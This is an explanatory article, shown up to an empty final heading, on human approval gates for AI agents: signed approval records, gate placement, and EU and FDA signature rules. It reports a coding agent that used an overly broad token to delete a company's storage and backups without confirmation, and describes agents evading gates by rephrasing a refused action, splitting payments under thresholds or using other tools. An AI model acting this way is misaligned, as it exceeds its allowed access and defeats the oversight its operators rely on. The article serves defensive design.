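# Human sign-off for AI agents: approvals signed by a server and approvals signed by a person

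## What an approval proves, and three ways of recording one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by operating other software. Agents edit files, query databases, send messages, deploy code and pay invoices. Many organisations require human sign-off for the most consequential steps, which means the software pauses, shows a person the proposed step, and continues only if that person approves it. The approval may be recorded as a single database entry or as a digital signature that an outsider can check years later.

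An agent acts through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a certain command on a certain database. A host program executes the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool invocation as any request that comes through a model and causes a system outside the model to read, write, transmit or act on information. The definition covers harmless lookups as well as deletions. Several parties may be involved in one call: the user who wanted the task done, the model that picked the action, the program that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request. A valid password therefore shows which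 program made the call, but not whether any person wanted it.

An approval gate is a point at which an agent's proposed action waits until someone or something approves it. A permission prompt is a gate that asks the user to allow one command or tool call while the agent works, as coding assistants do. Gates are common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes a case without a gate. According to the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, a coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its credentials and used an access token with far wider permissions than its purpose required. With a single call, the agent deleted a storage volume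 and the backups on it. The call required no confirmation, and the newest restore point was months old.

In an invented example, an engineer named Ana tells an agent to tidy a database. The agent finds a column that looks unused and issues a tool call to drop it, which would delete the column and its data. The column is in the live production customer table, which has 4 million rows. Company rules give the decision to Ben, who owns the service that runs on this table. An approval gate holds the call, a request appears on Ben's screen, he clicks "approve", and the database deletes the column. The agent, acting on Ana's instruction, is the initiator of the action, and Ben is the approver. The operator, which may be Ana and Ben's employer or an outside vendor, is the organisation that runs the approval system and its servers. The database is the executor, the system that carries out the action.

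### Four questions about one click

Suppose that six months later customer records turn out to be incomplete, and an auditor investigates. She has to answer four questions. Did Ben approve the deletion, or did someone else use his unlocked laptop? Was the approval for this column in the production table, or for a column of the same name in a test copy? Did the rules in force that day entitle the approver to decide? And did the approver judge the request, meaning that they understood what the company would lose and decided the loss was acceptable?

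Organisations often cannot trace their agents' actions to a responsible human. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% could do so across all their environments.

Proof of who someone is can also be mistaken for proof of what they approved. In *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, Gervais objects to systems that match an employee's face or fingerprint against a stored template and then label a file transfer "human-approved". He argues that recognising a person, showing that a living person took part and confirming that person's decision are separate claims that each need their own evidence. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines a purchasing employee who verifies her identity and approves an order. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes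 the quantity and the shipping address. The identity check is still correct, but the approval no longer matches the order. Both are trade-press opinion articles that offer arguments rather than data, but the arguments hold for any identity check.

Proving who approved an action also doesn't prove that they were entitled to approve it. Authentication establishes who a person or program is, and authorization determines whether the rules allow a requested action. Ana can authenticate successfully without being authorized to approve the deletion.

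### Keys, signatures and digests

What the auditor can find out depends on the record, and the stronger kinds of record rest on two tools from cryptography.

The first is the digital signature. A program generates two matching keys, which are in effect very long numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands the public key to anyone who wants it. From a message and the private key, software computes a signature; from the message, the signature and the public key, anyone can check that the two keys match and that the message is unchanged. Written as formulas:

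- signature = Sign(private key, message)
- Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false

If one character of the message changes, the signature check fails. A person who has the public key and many earlier signatures still cannot produce a new one.

That last property separates signatures from message authentication codes, which take less computation and use one secret key both to produce and to check the code. Anyone who can check such a code could also have produced it, so it is of no use to an outsider who doubts the operator. Schrock's draft specification for signed approval records, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), bars these codes from every step that an outside party has to verify. (Schrock writes for a company that develops the format, and the draft is a work in progress rather than a standard.) Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that receipts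 in the first author's earlier system proved nothing to third parties because they relied on a shared key.

The second tool is the digest, a short fingerprint of some content. SHA-256, a common function for computing digests, turns any input, from one command to a whole disk, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always yields the same digest. Two different inputs could in principle share a SHA-256 digest, but nobody has found such a pair. An action digest is the digest of an action's exact content, and a signature over it commits the signer to every detail of that content.

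Schrock uses the example of a wire transfer of 2.4 million dollars. The description of the action lists its type, the target system, the amount, the currency, the beneficiary's account, the initiator, the policy that applies and the time of the request. Software puts these fields into a fixed order and computes the SHA-256 digest of the result. The order is fixed because the same fields in another order would produce a different digest. The approver then signs the digest of a second structure, which contains the action digest, the approver's identifier, the exact version of the policy and an expiry time. In Ben's case, the fields would name the database, the table and the column. If someone replaces "test" in Ben's request with "production", the action digest changes and his signature no longer verifies.

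### Three records of the same approval

The simplest record of Ben's click is an unsigned row in the operator's database containing his name, the word "approved", a request number and a time. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends logging human decisions with their times and the reviewers' identities. This row would satisfy that recommendation.

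Agent runtimes, the software on which developers build agents, often record less. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google ADK, and found that none produces a signed approval record that a third party could verify. One had no built-in approval mechanism, and the other nine store an approval as an unsigned value, such as true or false, in the state of the running task. The researchers based this finding on their reading of the programming interfaces and did not test it experimentally. The audit excludes the proprietary coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. It also describes only what a runtime provides by default, and developers can add to that.

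Anyone who can write to the database can add an unsigned approval row, so an auditor can't tell from the row alone whether it records a real approval or was made up later by an administrator. She can only check it against other records the operator controls, such as backups and access logs.

With a server-signed approval, Ben logs in and clicks as before, and the operator's server then signs the record with a private key that the operator controls. The auditor can use the matching public key to verify that the record was signed with that private key and that nobody has altered it since. But she still has only the operator's word that Ben clicked, because the server could have signed the same record without him.

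A server signature improves on the unsigned row because an employee who can edit the database but cannot use the signing key can no longer rewrite an approval unnoticed. It does not protect against the operator, or against an intruder who controls the signing server. Schrock therefore says verifiers should treat such records as "evidence of operator assertion, not approver signature".

For a human-signed approval, Ben signs with a key that the operator does not hold. In current designs this is typically a passkey, a signing key that is stored on a phone, computer or security key and used after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The auditor can use Ben's public key to verify that his private key signed this action digest. The operator could not have produced that signature without the private key. The auditor still has to trust whoever told her that the public key belongs to Ben.

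Several such designs appeared in 2026. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), when an action needs a person's approval, its record includes the approver's passkey signature over a digest of the data describing the action. In *Human authorization in agentic workflows*, the company Tempo describes its own system, in which a user scans a fingerprint to sign the approval request. The server accepts the signature only if the request belongs to that user, is still pending and has not expired.

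Even a record signed by a person does not prove when it was signed. The signer's software writes the time into the record, so someone who steals the private key can sign an approval and backdate it. Schrock proposes independent evidence of the order of events, such as an earlier log entry that an outside party had already accepted.

### How far a signature reaches

A signature is evidence of which key signed an approval, and linking that key to a person takes further evidence. Schrock's sample record carries the identifier "jchen-controller", and the draft relies on a separate directory to establish that this is a human named Jordan Chen. If an approval is signed with Ben's key, the question of whether he approved narrows to whether he had control of his device and whether the directory was right about his key. Both are easier to investigate than who wrote a row that anyone with database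 access might have written.

Signatures are strongest at proving what the person approved, since the digest covers every detail of the action. But Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey device signs the value it receives without displaying it, so Ben sees only what the approval page shows him. If that page describes a test table while the digest is for the production table, the signature is still valid, and Ben has approved an action he never saw. Schrock ranks this as the most serious risk in his protocol.

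Rules outside the signature determine who is entitled to approve. If Ana had approved the deletion with her own key, her signature would still have passed verification. A signed record can make entitlement easier to check by including the approver's identifier and the policy version, so that the auditor can check the approver against that policy. But somebody has to have written a rule that excludes Ana, and some system has to enforce it.

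No signature can prove that Ben judged the request. Surapani and colleagues divide non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot credibly deny having approved something, into two levels. The first, proof that the holder of a key made a signature, is reliably achievable. The second, proof that a human understood and intended the specific effect, is an open problem, and they hold that more cryptography cannot solve it. Part of their concern is the gap between a broad instruction and the action an agent derives from it. Ana asked for a tidy database, and her signature on that instruction would not show that she wanted this column deleted. A gate that shows Ben the exact action removes that gap, but his signature still doesn't show how carefully he considered the action. If a billing job still reads the column, his signature is just as valid if he approved the deletion in two seconds as if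 he spent twenty minutes looking for such jobs first.

Schrock advises organisations to monitor how long approvers take to sign and how often they refuse, which gives indirect evidence of whether they review requests. Signing times near the minimum suggest approval without review. If approvers never refuse, either all the requests are sound or the approval step is a formality. These figures describe a pattern over many approvals, so they can cast doubt on a single approval but can't show whether it was reviewed. They also don't give the catch rate, which is the share of harmful or faulty actions put to an approver that the approver refuses. Measuring that requires knowing which actions were harmful or faulty.

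*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) notes that signatures and logs cannot prove in advance that an action is correct or safe. It proposes that selected actions carry a cryptographic proof that they meet a stated condition. For Ana's agent, the condition might be that no program has read the column in the past ninety days. A machine could check the proof, so the check would not depend on Ben's attention. It would depend instead on the judgment of the person who writes the condition. The ninety-day condition, for example, would miss a billing job that runs once a year.

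## Where an approval gate stands and how it holds an action back

A signed approval is of little use if the action could have gone ahead without it. Whether an action waits for approval depends on where the gate stands between the agent and the executor, and on which program enforces the wait.

### Four common gates

*Human-in-the-loop*, part of OpenAI's Agents SDK documentation, contains a small example of a permission prompt. When the agent tries to use a tool that needs approval, the program prints the agent's name, the tool's name and the inputs in the terminal, and the user answers yes or no. Each prompt shows the user the exact call, but not the combined effect of a series of calls, such as the forty an agent might need to tidy a database.

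Approval of a plan comes earlier. The agent lists the steps it intends to take, and a person approves or changes them before the work starts. Developers can build such a gate in LangGraph, a framework from LangChain. Its "interrupt" function pauses the agent at any chosen point in the code, and a reviewer can edit the agent's saved working data before it continues. If the plan is part of that data, Ben can delete the step that drops the column. But a plan may say only "remove unused columns", and agents revise their plans as they work. Software that implements Schrock's format must therefore pass a test that checks whether it requires a new approval when a plan grows beyond the approved action.

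A pull request is a proposed code change that other developers can read before it joins the main version. Coding agents can open pull requests too, and a team that keeps its code on GitHub can block the change until a reviewer approves it. Ana's agent might put its deletion into a migration script, a file of database changes that runs with the next release, and Ben would then review the script. This gate covers the text of the change, but the column is deleted later, when a system runs the script. An agent with direct access to the database could delete the column without a script.

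The last of the four is the hold before a deployment. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes jobs that wait for a person to approve or reject them, typically because they would put new code into production. A team can name several required reviewers, but only one of them has to approve. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, so a company on one of these plans cannot use this gate for private code. GitHub also offers a wait timer, which delays a job by up to 30 days. The timer alone is not an approval gate, because the job goes ahead when the time is up even if nobody has looked at it.

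### One request, from the rule to the result

Suppose Ana's agent requests the deletion directly, through a database tool. The host program first checks the request against a rule, which in OpenAI's SDK the developer attaches to the tool. The rule can require approval every time, for example for a tool that cancels customer orders, or it can be a function that checks the inputs. One of OpenAI's samples requires approval for an email only if the subject contains the word "spam". For Ana's agent, the function could check for the words "DROP COLUMN" in any command to the production database. Rules that match text are easy to write, but they can miss destructive commands. This one would let the agent overwrite all 4 million values in the column with blanks.

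If the rule requires approval and no decision is recorded for this call, the SDK adds the call to a list of pending approvals instead of executing it, finishes the current turn and returns the list to the application. When one agent uses another as a tool, the inner agent's pending calls appear in the same list. If the application answers only some of the requests, the approved calls continue and the run pauses again for the rest.

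Ben may take hours to answer, but the agent does not have to keep running while it waits. The SDK can convert the run's state into text, which the application stores in a database and reloads after he decides. LangGraph also saves the state and waits indefinitely. Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, lets an agent wait for hours or days without using computing resources.

The request then has to reach Ben, and the frameworks leave much of this to the developer. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, uses an expense claim as an example. The waiting process reports its status, the agent adds the claim to a list, and a web page displays the list with buttons to approve or reject. Further sample code schedules a reminder after 4 hours and an escalation to a manager after 24. Cloudflare advises developers to show users exactly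 what the action will do, including all its inputs. Developers also have to decide who may press the buttons, because an approval list that the whole company can open offers little protection.

When someone presses "approve", Cloudflare's sample code writes a row to an audit table and then releases the waiting process. The row records the process number, the decision, who made it, the time and an optional reason. It omits the action's inputs, so an auditor would need another record to see which column Ben agreed to delete. Cloudflare calls this table immutable, but the code that creates it does nothing to prevent later changes. The button in the sample web page always sends the name "admin", which a real system would have to replace with the identity of the logged-in user.

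Resuming is tricky because the agent stopped in the middle of a program. OpenAI's SDK loads the saved state and continues from the point of interruption. Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which the model writes a short program that calls tools, reruns that program from the start. Calls that had already finished return their logged results, the approved call executes for the first time, and the program continues. LangGraph restarts the step that was paused and repeats any code before the pause. If that code opened a ticket to notify Ben, the restart opens a second ticket. LangChain advises developers to place actions with outside effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

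If Ben refuses, the SDK sends the model a rejection message, which the developer can write. The model then continues with that message in its context. After a bare "no", it may try to get the same result another way, such as blanking the column instead of dropping it. A message that explains the refusal makes this less likely, but only a rule that covers both methods will prevent it.

### Late answers, changed policies and second use

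Approvers go on holiday and miss messages, so a gate needs a rule for when no one answers. None of the four products described here treats a missing answer as approval. Cloudflare's sample expense process waits 7 days, then reports a timeout and stops with an error, leaving the expense unprocessed. In Temporal's example, a risky action is cancelled if time runs out, as if someone had rejected it. According to GitHub's guide for an older server release, a deployment job fails automatically after 30 days without approval. In LangGraph, the action stays pending until the developer's own code ends the wait.

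A long time limit spares the agent from starting again, but the facts behind the request can change while it awaits approval. The agent may have found the column unused on Monday, but another team might start using it on Wednesday. LangChain recommends that after a long pause the program re-read outside facts such as prices, stock levels and policies before it acts.

The approval policy may also change during the wait. In Schrock's format, the approver's signature covers the exact version of the policy, and the verifying system evaluates its current policy again before the action. Suppose Ben approves the deletion on Monday, when the policy asks for one approver, and on Tuesday the company starts to require two. Ben's approval no longer counts, even though the policy has kept its name. The drawback is that even an unrelated edit to the policy voids every approval still waiting for execution,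 because the signature covers the whole policy text.

OpenAI's SDK has no such built-in check. OpenAI explains that if the SDK finds a stored decision for a call, it proceeds without asking again. For approvals that take a long time, OpenAI suggests keeping the old version of the SDK installed alongside the new one, so that a paused run can resume with the code it started with. This avoids software errors, but if the approval rules are part of the agent's code, the run also resumes with the old rules, and the developer has to compare them with current policy separately.

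An approval should also work only once. In OpenAI's SDK, an approval normally applies to one call, which the software identifies by a unique number. An "always approve" option extends it to every later call to the same tool during that run, whatever the inputs. The setting stays in effect even if the application saves the run and loads it days later. If Ben chose this option while approving a deletion in a test table, the agent could use the same database tool to delete a production column without asking him again.

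Schrock has the executor check whether an approval has already been used. The executor keeps a list of used approvals, and it looks up an approval and marks it as used in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies that arrived at the same instant could both pass. When the modellers removed the marking step from one of the formal models behind the draft, the checking software found a sequence in which one receipt authorised two executions. Two executors that do not share a list could each accept the same approval, and nothing in the signed record would reveal it.

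Even with single-use approvals, an agent may send an approved payment and lose the connection before confirmation arrives, so it can't tell whether the money moved. Schrock states that a valid approval does not make such an action safe to retry. The agent first has to find out from the payment system what happened. LangChain warns of the same problem when a step takes effect but fails before it finishes, and suggests that the receiving system detect and discard duplicates.

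### States and outcomes in the draft on authorization receipts

Schrock submitted his specification to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream, so it is one author's proposal and not a standard. Such drafts expire after six months at most, and the August 2026 text expires in February 2027. The draft is still useful here because it specifies details that the product guides leave to developers.

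Each attempt to obtain an approval begins as "requested". If the policy calls for several approvers, the attempt is "partially approved" after the first signature, which does not yet permit the action. Once enough people have signed, the attempt is "approved". It becomes "committed" when the executor uses the approval, which means that the approval is used up but does not prove that the action succeeded. An attempt can also end as "denied" or "expired", and an approved request expires if the executor does not use it in time. The committed, denied and expired states are final, so a second try needs a new request.

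Before the action, a verifying program checks the signatures, the approvers, the time limit, the policy and the match between approval and action. It returns one of three results:

- **Satisfied:** the evidence passes every check that the policy requires. This still is not permission, because the system that grants access makes the final decision and may have other reasons to refuse.
- **Refuse:** the program has found a definite fault. The approval may be for another table, may have expired, or may carry too few signatures.
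- **Indeterminate:** the program could not complete a required check, for instance because the server that lists cancelled keys did not respond.

Under Schrock's rules, a server outage during the check gives an indeterminate result, which does not let the action through. Staff can see that the fault lies with the check, so they can restore the server and run the check again while Ben's approval is still valid. A system that could return only yes or no would have to treat the outage as one of the two. Treating it as a yes would let an attacker get a cancelled key accepted by knocking out the server, while treating it as a no would leave staff unable to tell a broken server from a forged approval.

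There is little evidence that this procedure works in practice. Schrock reports one reference program and 27 generated test cases, all from the same code repository, and states that they are not independent tests.

### Why the place of enforcement matters

When the gate is inside the agent's own software, one program runs the agent, holds the database password and decides whether to wait for approval. A programming mistake can remove the wait. For example, LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, a signal that programs normally use to report errors. Developers often wrap code in a general error handler so that one failure does not stop the whole program. LangChain warns that a handler wrapped around the pause will catch the exception, and LangGraph will never receive it. If the next line deletes the column, the agent deletes it without asking Ben.

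A gate on one tool also does not block other routes to the same system. For example, even with a permission prompt on a database tool, the agent that wiped PocketOS's storage could still have used its access token through a different tool.

Schrock distinguishes three arrangements and requires operators to declare which one they use. In the weakest, the action runs independently of the approval, and the approval record is used only for later audit. In the middle one, a separate program stands between the agent and the password, and it uses the password for the agent's request only after checking the approval. Schrock considers this strong protection against the agent's own errors and against prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file misleads the model into following an attacker's instructions. However, anyone who controls that program's code can still bypass the gate.

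In the strongest arrangement, the executor itself checks the approval immediately before acting and refuses to act if the check fails. Even if the agent's software crashes, skips a step or falls under an attacker's control, the action does not happen without a valid approval. Only someone who controls the executor can get around the gate. Surapani and colleagues connect this to complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every access when it occurs instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

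GitHub's hold before deployment has much of this strength, because GitHub runs the job and the agent's software plays no part in the wait. But it holds back only jobs that run through GitHub. If the agent's machine also stores a password for the production servers, the agent can deploy without starting a GitHub job.

Ordinary databases can't check signed approvals on their own. Ana's company could put a small service in front of its database to check them, and give that service the only password that allows deletions. This would be the middle arrangement, since an administrator who controls the service could change its code. It would still stop an agent that ignored its own permission prompt.

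When another system holds the approval, the agent's software must still detect when it can continue. LangChain recommends that the agent submit the job to the outside system, save the job's number and pause. When someone resumes the agent with a message, the agent should treat it only as a sign that a person has returned, and look up the job's status for the decision. If the job is still pending, the agent pauses again. A mistaken or forged "approved" message therefore has no effect on the database.

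The provider of a tool can also add a gate. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such connections, which lets a tool's server request input from the user during a call. Cloudflare describes two forms of this request. In one, the agent's software displays a form and sends back the answer, so the provider has to trust that software. In the other, the user opens a separate page, for example to authorise a payment, and can answer there directly.

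The formal proofs behind Schrock's draft show that nobody can bypass the gate in the modeled system. They do not cover an operator who installs one of the weaker arrangements. Schrock forbids operators to claim a stronger arrangement than the one they run. Each approval record is supposed to name the one in use, but his reference software does not yet write that entry.

### Sorting the actions that need approval

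A gate on every action would stop most work. Cloudflare recommends approval only for actions with meaningful consequences and lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders among high-stakes operations. In Schrock's format, an agent can state why it is asking a human: the action cannot be undone, it is too large, it has no precedent, the agent is too unsure of its own assessment, the agent lacks the authority, or a fixed rule requires approval.

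Whether an action needs approval depends mostly on four properties. Irreversibility matters because approval is the last chance to prevent damage that nobody can repair. Size determines how much damage one mistake can do. Reach outside the organisation makes a mistake harder to correct, since a company can restore its own database but cannot take back an email that a customer has read. Novelty matters because the agent's past record is weak evidence of how it will handle an action it has never performed or a business partner it has never dealt with.

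Applied to five actions that Ana's agent might propose, these properties could give the following rules:

| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | Size | Leaves the organisation? | Done before? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the empty values in the column | Nothing to undo | One query | No | Often | No approval |
| Drop the column in the test copy | Yes, by making a new copy | Test data only | No | Often | No approval |
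| Correct a misspelt city in production and save the old values | Yes | 12 rows | No | Often | No approval up to 100 rows a day |
| Drop the column in production | Only from a backup, which may be out of date | 4 million rows | No | Rarely | Approval |
| Send customer records to an outside data-cleaning firm | No | 500 records | Yes | Never with this firm | Approval |

The first action might still need a gate in a company whose data are secret, because an agent that reads the data could later pass them on. The second is safe only if the target really is the test copy, so the rule should take the database's name from the connection itself and ignore the agent's description. Similarly, Schrock bars operators from relaxing a rule because of the agent's stated reason for asking, since an attacker who controls the agent could make it give whatever reason worked.

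The third action has a daily limit because an agent could get around a per-command limit by changing 12 rows at a time until it had changed the whole table. Payment thresholds have the same weakness. Schrock's sample policy applies to wire transfers of more than 100,000 dollars, so an agent could avoid it by splitting his example transfer of 2.4 million dollars into 25 payments of 96,000. He recommends velocity rules, which limit how much an agent may do in a given period. Surapani and colleagues count aggregation bounds, or limits on what separate calls may add up to, among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization. Such a limit needs a running total across every tool and agent that can reach the same account, but a gate attached to a single tool counts only what passes through that tool.

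## Approvals signed by a server on a person's behalf

When Ben clicks "approve" in a system that signs on a server, his computer sends a short, unsigned message to the operator's server, which turns it into a signed record.

### From login to signature

When Ben logs in, the server usually checks his login only once, however strong it is, and then opens a session. It sends his browser a long random value, the session token, which the browser returns with every later request. Until the session ends, the server treats any request with that token as Ben's. A colleague at his unlocked laptop can therefore approve in his name, and so can malicious software that copies the token.

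The approval page shows the agent's request to drop the column. When Ben clicks, the browser sends the request number, the word "approve" and the token. The server looks up the token's account, checks that this account may approve the request, and takes the details of the action from its own database. It then assembles a record with Ben's account name, the action digest, the policy version, the decision and the time. It signs a digest of the record with the operator's private key and stores the signature with the record.

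The operator may keep that private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes signatures without releasing the key. This prevents a thief from copying the key, but someone who controls the server can still misuse it, because the module signs any digest the server submits, whether or not anyone clicked to approve.

The record amounts to the operator's statement that the account "ben" approved this deletion at 14:32. The server supplied every part of that statement, including the claim that there was a click. Login records and network logs may support it, but the operator usually keeps those too.

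If the operator promptly deposits the record's digest with an outside party, nobody can later claim that the operator invented the record after the data loss came to light. The deposit would still not prove that Ben clicked.

In this procedure, the server uses one key to sign for every approver in the company. In remote signing, the server instead stores a separate key for each person and uses Ben's key only when he authorises a signature.

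### The operator's own key at GitHub and DigiCert

GitHub signs with its own key on a large scale, although it signs code changes rather than approvals. Programmers record each change in a commit, which includes the author's name, but Git, the program that creates commits, accepts any name. The blogger safnet (2025) demonstrated this by manually creating a commit with the details of GitHub's coding agent. The commit looked like the agent's work, except that it lacked the green "Verified" badge.

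GitHub puts a "Verified" badge on commits whose signatures it can verify. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that developers can sign commits on their own computers with their own keys. When they edit code on the website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key and publishes the matching public key. Commits that different developers make on the website therefore carry signatures from the same key, and outsiders rely on GitHub to identify the account that made each commit. The badge reads the same whether the developer's key or GitHub's key made the signature.

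GitHub also limits what it signs. If a developer merges a change with the "rebase and merge" option, GitHub creates modified copies of the original commits and leaves them unsigned. GitHub says it can't sign the copies as its own because it didn't truly create them, and it has no access to the developer's private key. For bots, GitHub verifies a signature only if the bot's request contains no custom author information, which keeps a bot from obtaining a verified commit in a person's name.

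A commit may have a valid signature even though its named author never agreed to it. When one person writes a change and another commits it, only the committer signs. If the author has turned on vigilant mode, which is off by default, GitHub labels such commits "Partially verified" because the signature "doesn't guarantee the consent of the author".

In April 2026, GitHub began to sign its coding agent's commits as well. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) describes the signature as a reason to be confident that the agent made the commit and nobody has tampered with it. Many teams have a rule that rejects unsigned commits, which used to block the agent's work. In 2025, safnet had to switch the rule off to accept that work. The agent's commits now satisfy the rule, so teams can no longer treat it as a sign that a human vouched for every commit.

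According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each of the agent's commits lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the log of the agent's session. That person is named even if they haven't read the commit. An auditor can see who assigned the task and how the agent did it, but needs a separate record to find out whether anyone approved the result.

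The value of GitHub's signature also depends on who runs the server. On github.com, GitHub controls the key and normally has no stake in a dispute between Ben and his employer. But a company can run its own copy of the product, GitHub Enterprise Server. GitHub's *About web commit signing* explains that the company's administrators can then turn web signing on or off and replace the private key. If Ben's employer runs the server this way, Ben would be disputing a record signed by his employer's own server.

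Companies use Software Trust Manager, a service from the digital certificate seller DigiCert, to sign software releases so that customers can verify where a program came from. A person must consent before the signature is made. According to DigiCert's *Signing approver*, the person who decides on high-risk requests compares each one with outside evidence, such as a change ticket, and checks that the key, certificate, requester and files match it. The approver rejects the request or asks for clarification if evidence is missing or the wrong team has access. A release can also limit signing to certain dates, users and keys, and cap the number of signatures.

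Someone who downloads the program can verify from the signature that the company's key signed it, but not who approved the signing. The audit and signature logs record the requester, the approver, the time and the history of the action. DigiCert advises approvers to copy the log reference into the change ticket, which gives an auditor a second place to look. The approver role does not exist by default, so each DigiCert customer has to create it and assign its permissions.

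### Remote signing step by step

With remote signing, Ben has his own key, but a server stores it. A provider checks his identity, generates a key pair for him inside protected hardware and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to Ben. The private key stays in the hardware. When Ben approves the deletion, the operator's approval system sends the provider a digest of the record. Ben authorises the signature, perhaps in the provider's app on his phone. The hardware signs the digest with his private key, and the provider returns the signature to the operator. The auditor can now verify the record with a public key that belongs to Ben alone.

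How much this adds depends on what keeps the provider from using the key without Ben. The European standard EN 419 241-1, *Trustworthy Systems Supporting Server Signing*, defines two levels of assurance that only the signer controls the key:

- **Level 1:** the signing application on the server authenticates Ben and then uses his key. Someone who controls that application could skip the authentication and sign as Ben.
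- **Level 2:** a separate program in a tamper-protected environment, the signature activation module, guards the key. It uses the key only after it receives signature activation data from Ben, which tie his authentication to his key and to the particular digest. The aim is a high level of confidence that the key is under his sole control.

The edition from DIN, the German standards body, adds requirements at level 2 for the activation data, the protocol that collects the data and key management. TÜV NORD, a German testing company, certified one such product, proNEXT SignatureActivationModule, which combines an activation module with certified cryptographic hardware. The provider manages the signer's key, and the module uses the activation data to unlock it.

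At level 2, an intruder who takes over only the operator's approval server can request a signature from Ben but can't complete one without his activation data. The intruder could still try to trick Ben by displaying a harmless action and sending the digest of a different one for signing. An auditor also has to trust that the provider's module works as certified and that the provider issued the certificate to the right person.

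### "Sole control" in European law

EU law accepts remote signing under certain conditions. *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, defines an electronic signature broadly, as electronic data that a person attaches to other data and uses to sign. Ben's recorded click probably meets this definition. A court cannot reject such a signature as evidence merely because it is electronic, but national law determines its legal effect.

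An advanced electronic signature must meet the four conditions of Article 26: it must be uniquely linked to the signer, identify the signer, make any later change to the signed data detectable, and be created with a key that the signer "can, with a high level of confidence, use under his sole control". A qualified signature is an advanced signature that also requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a provider that a national supervisory body has granted qualified status. It has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

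On a plain reading, an approval signed with the operator's own key does not meet Article 26. The operator uses the same key for every approver, so the signature isn't uniquely linked to Ben, and he doesn't control the key. The signature is closer to an electronic seal, which the regulation defines separately as a way for a company to vouch for the origin and integrity of data. A company can also seal software code, which is the closest equivalent to the releases that DigiCert's customers sign.

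A remote signature can meet Article 26 because a signer can have sole control of the key without possessing the signing device. The regulation's introductory paragraphs let the signer entrust the device to a third party if procedures ensure that only the signer controls the use of the key. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that no suitable technical standards for provider-run signing devices were available when the Commission set its rules on such devices in 2016. Two suitable European standards appeared in 2018.

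In 2024 the European Union amended the regulation to add rules for remote devices. Only a qualified provider may generate, manage or back up a signer's key for such a device, and only at the signer's request. Providers may copy keys only for backup, must protect the copies to the same standard as the originals, and may keep no more copies than they need to continue the service. Certification of a device lasts at most five years and requires a vulnerability assessment every two years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1567* (2025) sets technical rules that will apply from 19 August 2027. For example, providers will have to scan their networks for vulnerabilities at least once a quarter.

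Certification covers the hardware and system software that protect the key, but it does not have to cover the application in which the person signs. A certified device can therefore protect Ben's key while an uncertified approval page describes the wrong table to him.

Many approvals of agent actions fall outside these rules because the regulation exempts signing services that operate only within a closed system, such as one for a company's internal procedures. Ben's employer can therefore run its own approval server without meeting the requirements for providers, but the server will not produce qualified signatures. This hardly matters for deleting a column, since a company rarely needs the equivalent of a handwritten signature to change its own database. It may matter if a manager has to sign a supplier contract that an agent prepared.

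Cost may also discourage companies from using qualified signatures for routine approvals. The Cloud Signature Consortium's *The EU digital identity wallet* (2024) discusses remote signing through the EU's new identity app. The consortium, an industry group with an interest in remote signing, urges governments to fund free signatures for non-professional use. It warns that the associated costs and the unclear boundary between professional and non-professional use could slow adoption. Ben's approvals at work would presumably count as professional.

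### A signature with a stated meaning in US drug regulation

US rules for companies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focus on the signing procedure and do not require the signer to have a cryptographic key. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually cited as 21 CFR Part 11, applies to electronic records that FDA regulations require. It would not normally cover Ana's customer table, but it could apply when an agent corrects a drug factory's production records and a quality manager has to approve the correction.

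Under Part 11, a signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. If a record shows only that the manager signed, she could later claim that she had confirmed reading the correction but had not approved it. The meaning must appear wherever people read the record, including on a printout.

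Companies must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can remove the signature or copy it to another record by ordinary means. A server signature over the whole record meets this requirement well, because it fails verification on any other record.

Part 11 requires more than a click in an open session. A signature without biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password. Someone who signs several records in one continuous session must use all the components for the first signature and at least one personal component for each later one. The manager would have to enter her password for every approval, and a colleague who found her laptop unlocked could not sign for her without it.

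To limit misuse by insiders, the rules also require companies to ensure that using another person's signature takes at least two people working together. An approval server that lets a single administrator sign as the manager would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Companies must also check each person's identity before giving them a signature, keep audit trails that preserve earlier entries, and hold people accountable for what they sign.

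If a company meets all the requirements, the FDA treats its electronic signatures as equivalent to handwritten ones. An FDA inspector can examine the system behind the record, but an outsider who receives only the record can't verify that the company followed the procedure.

### Convenience against independent evidence

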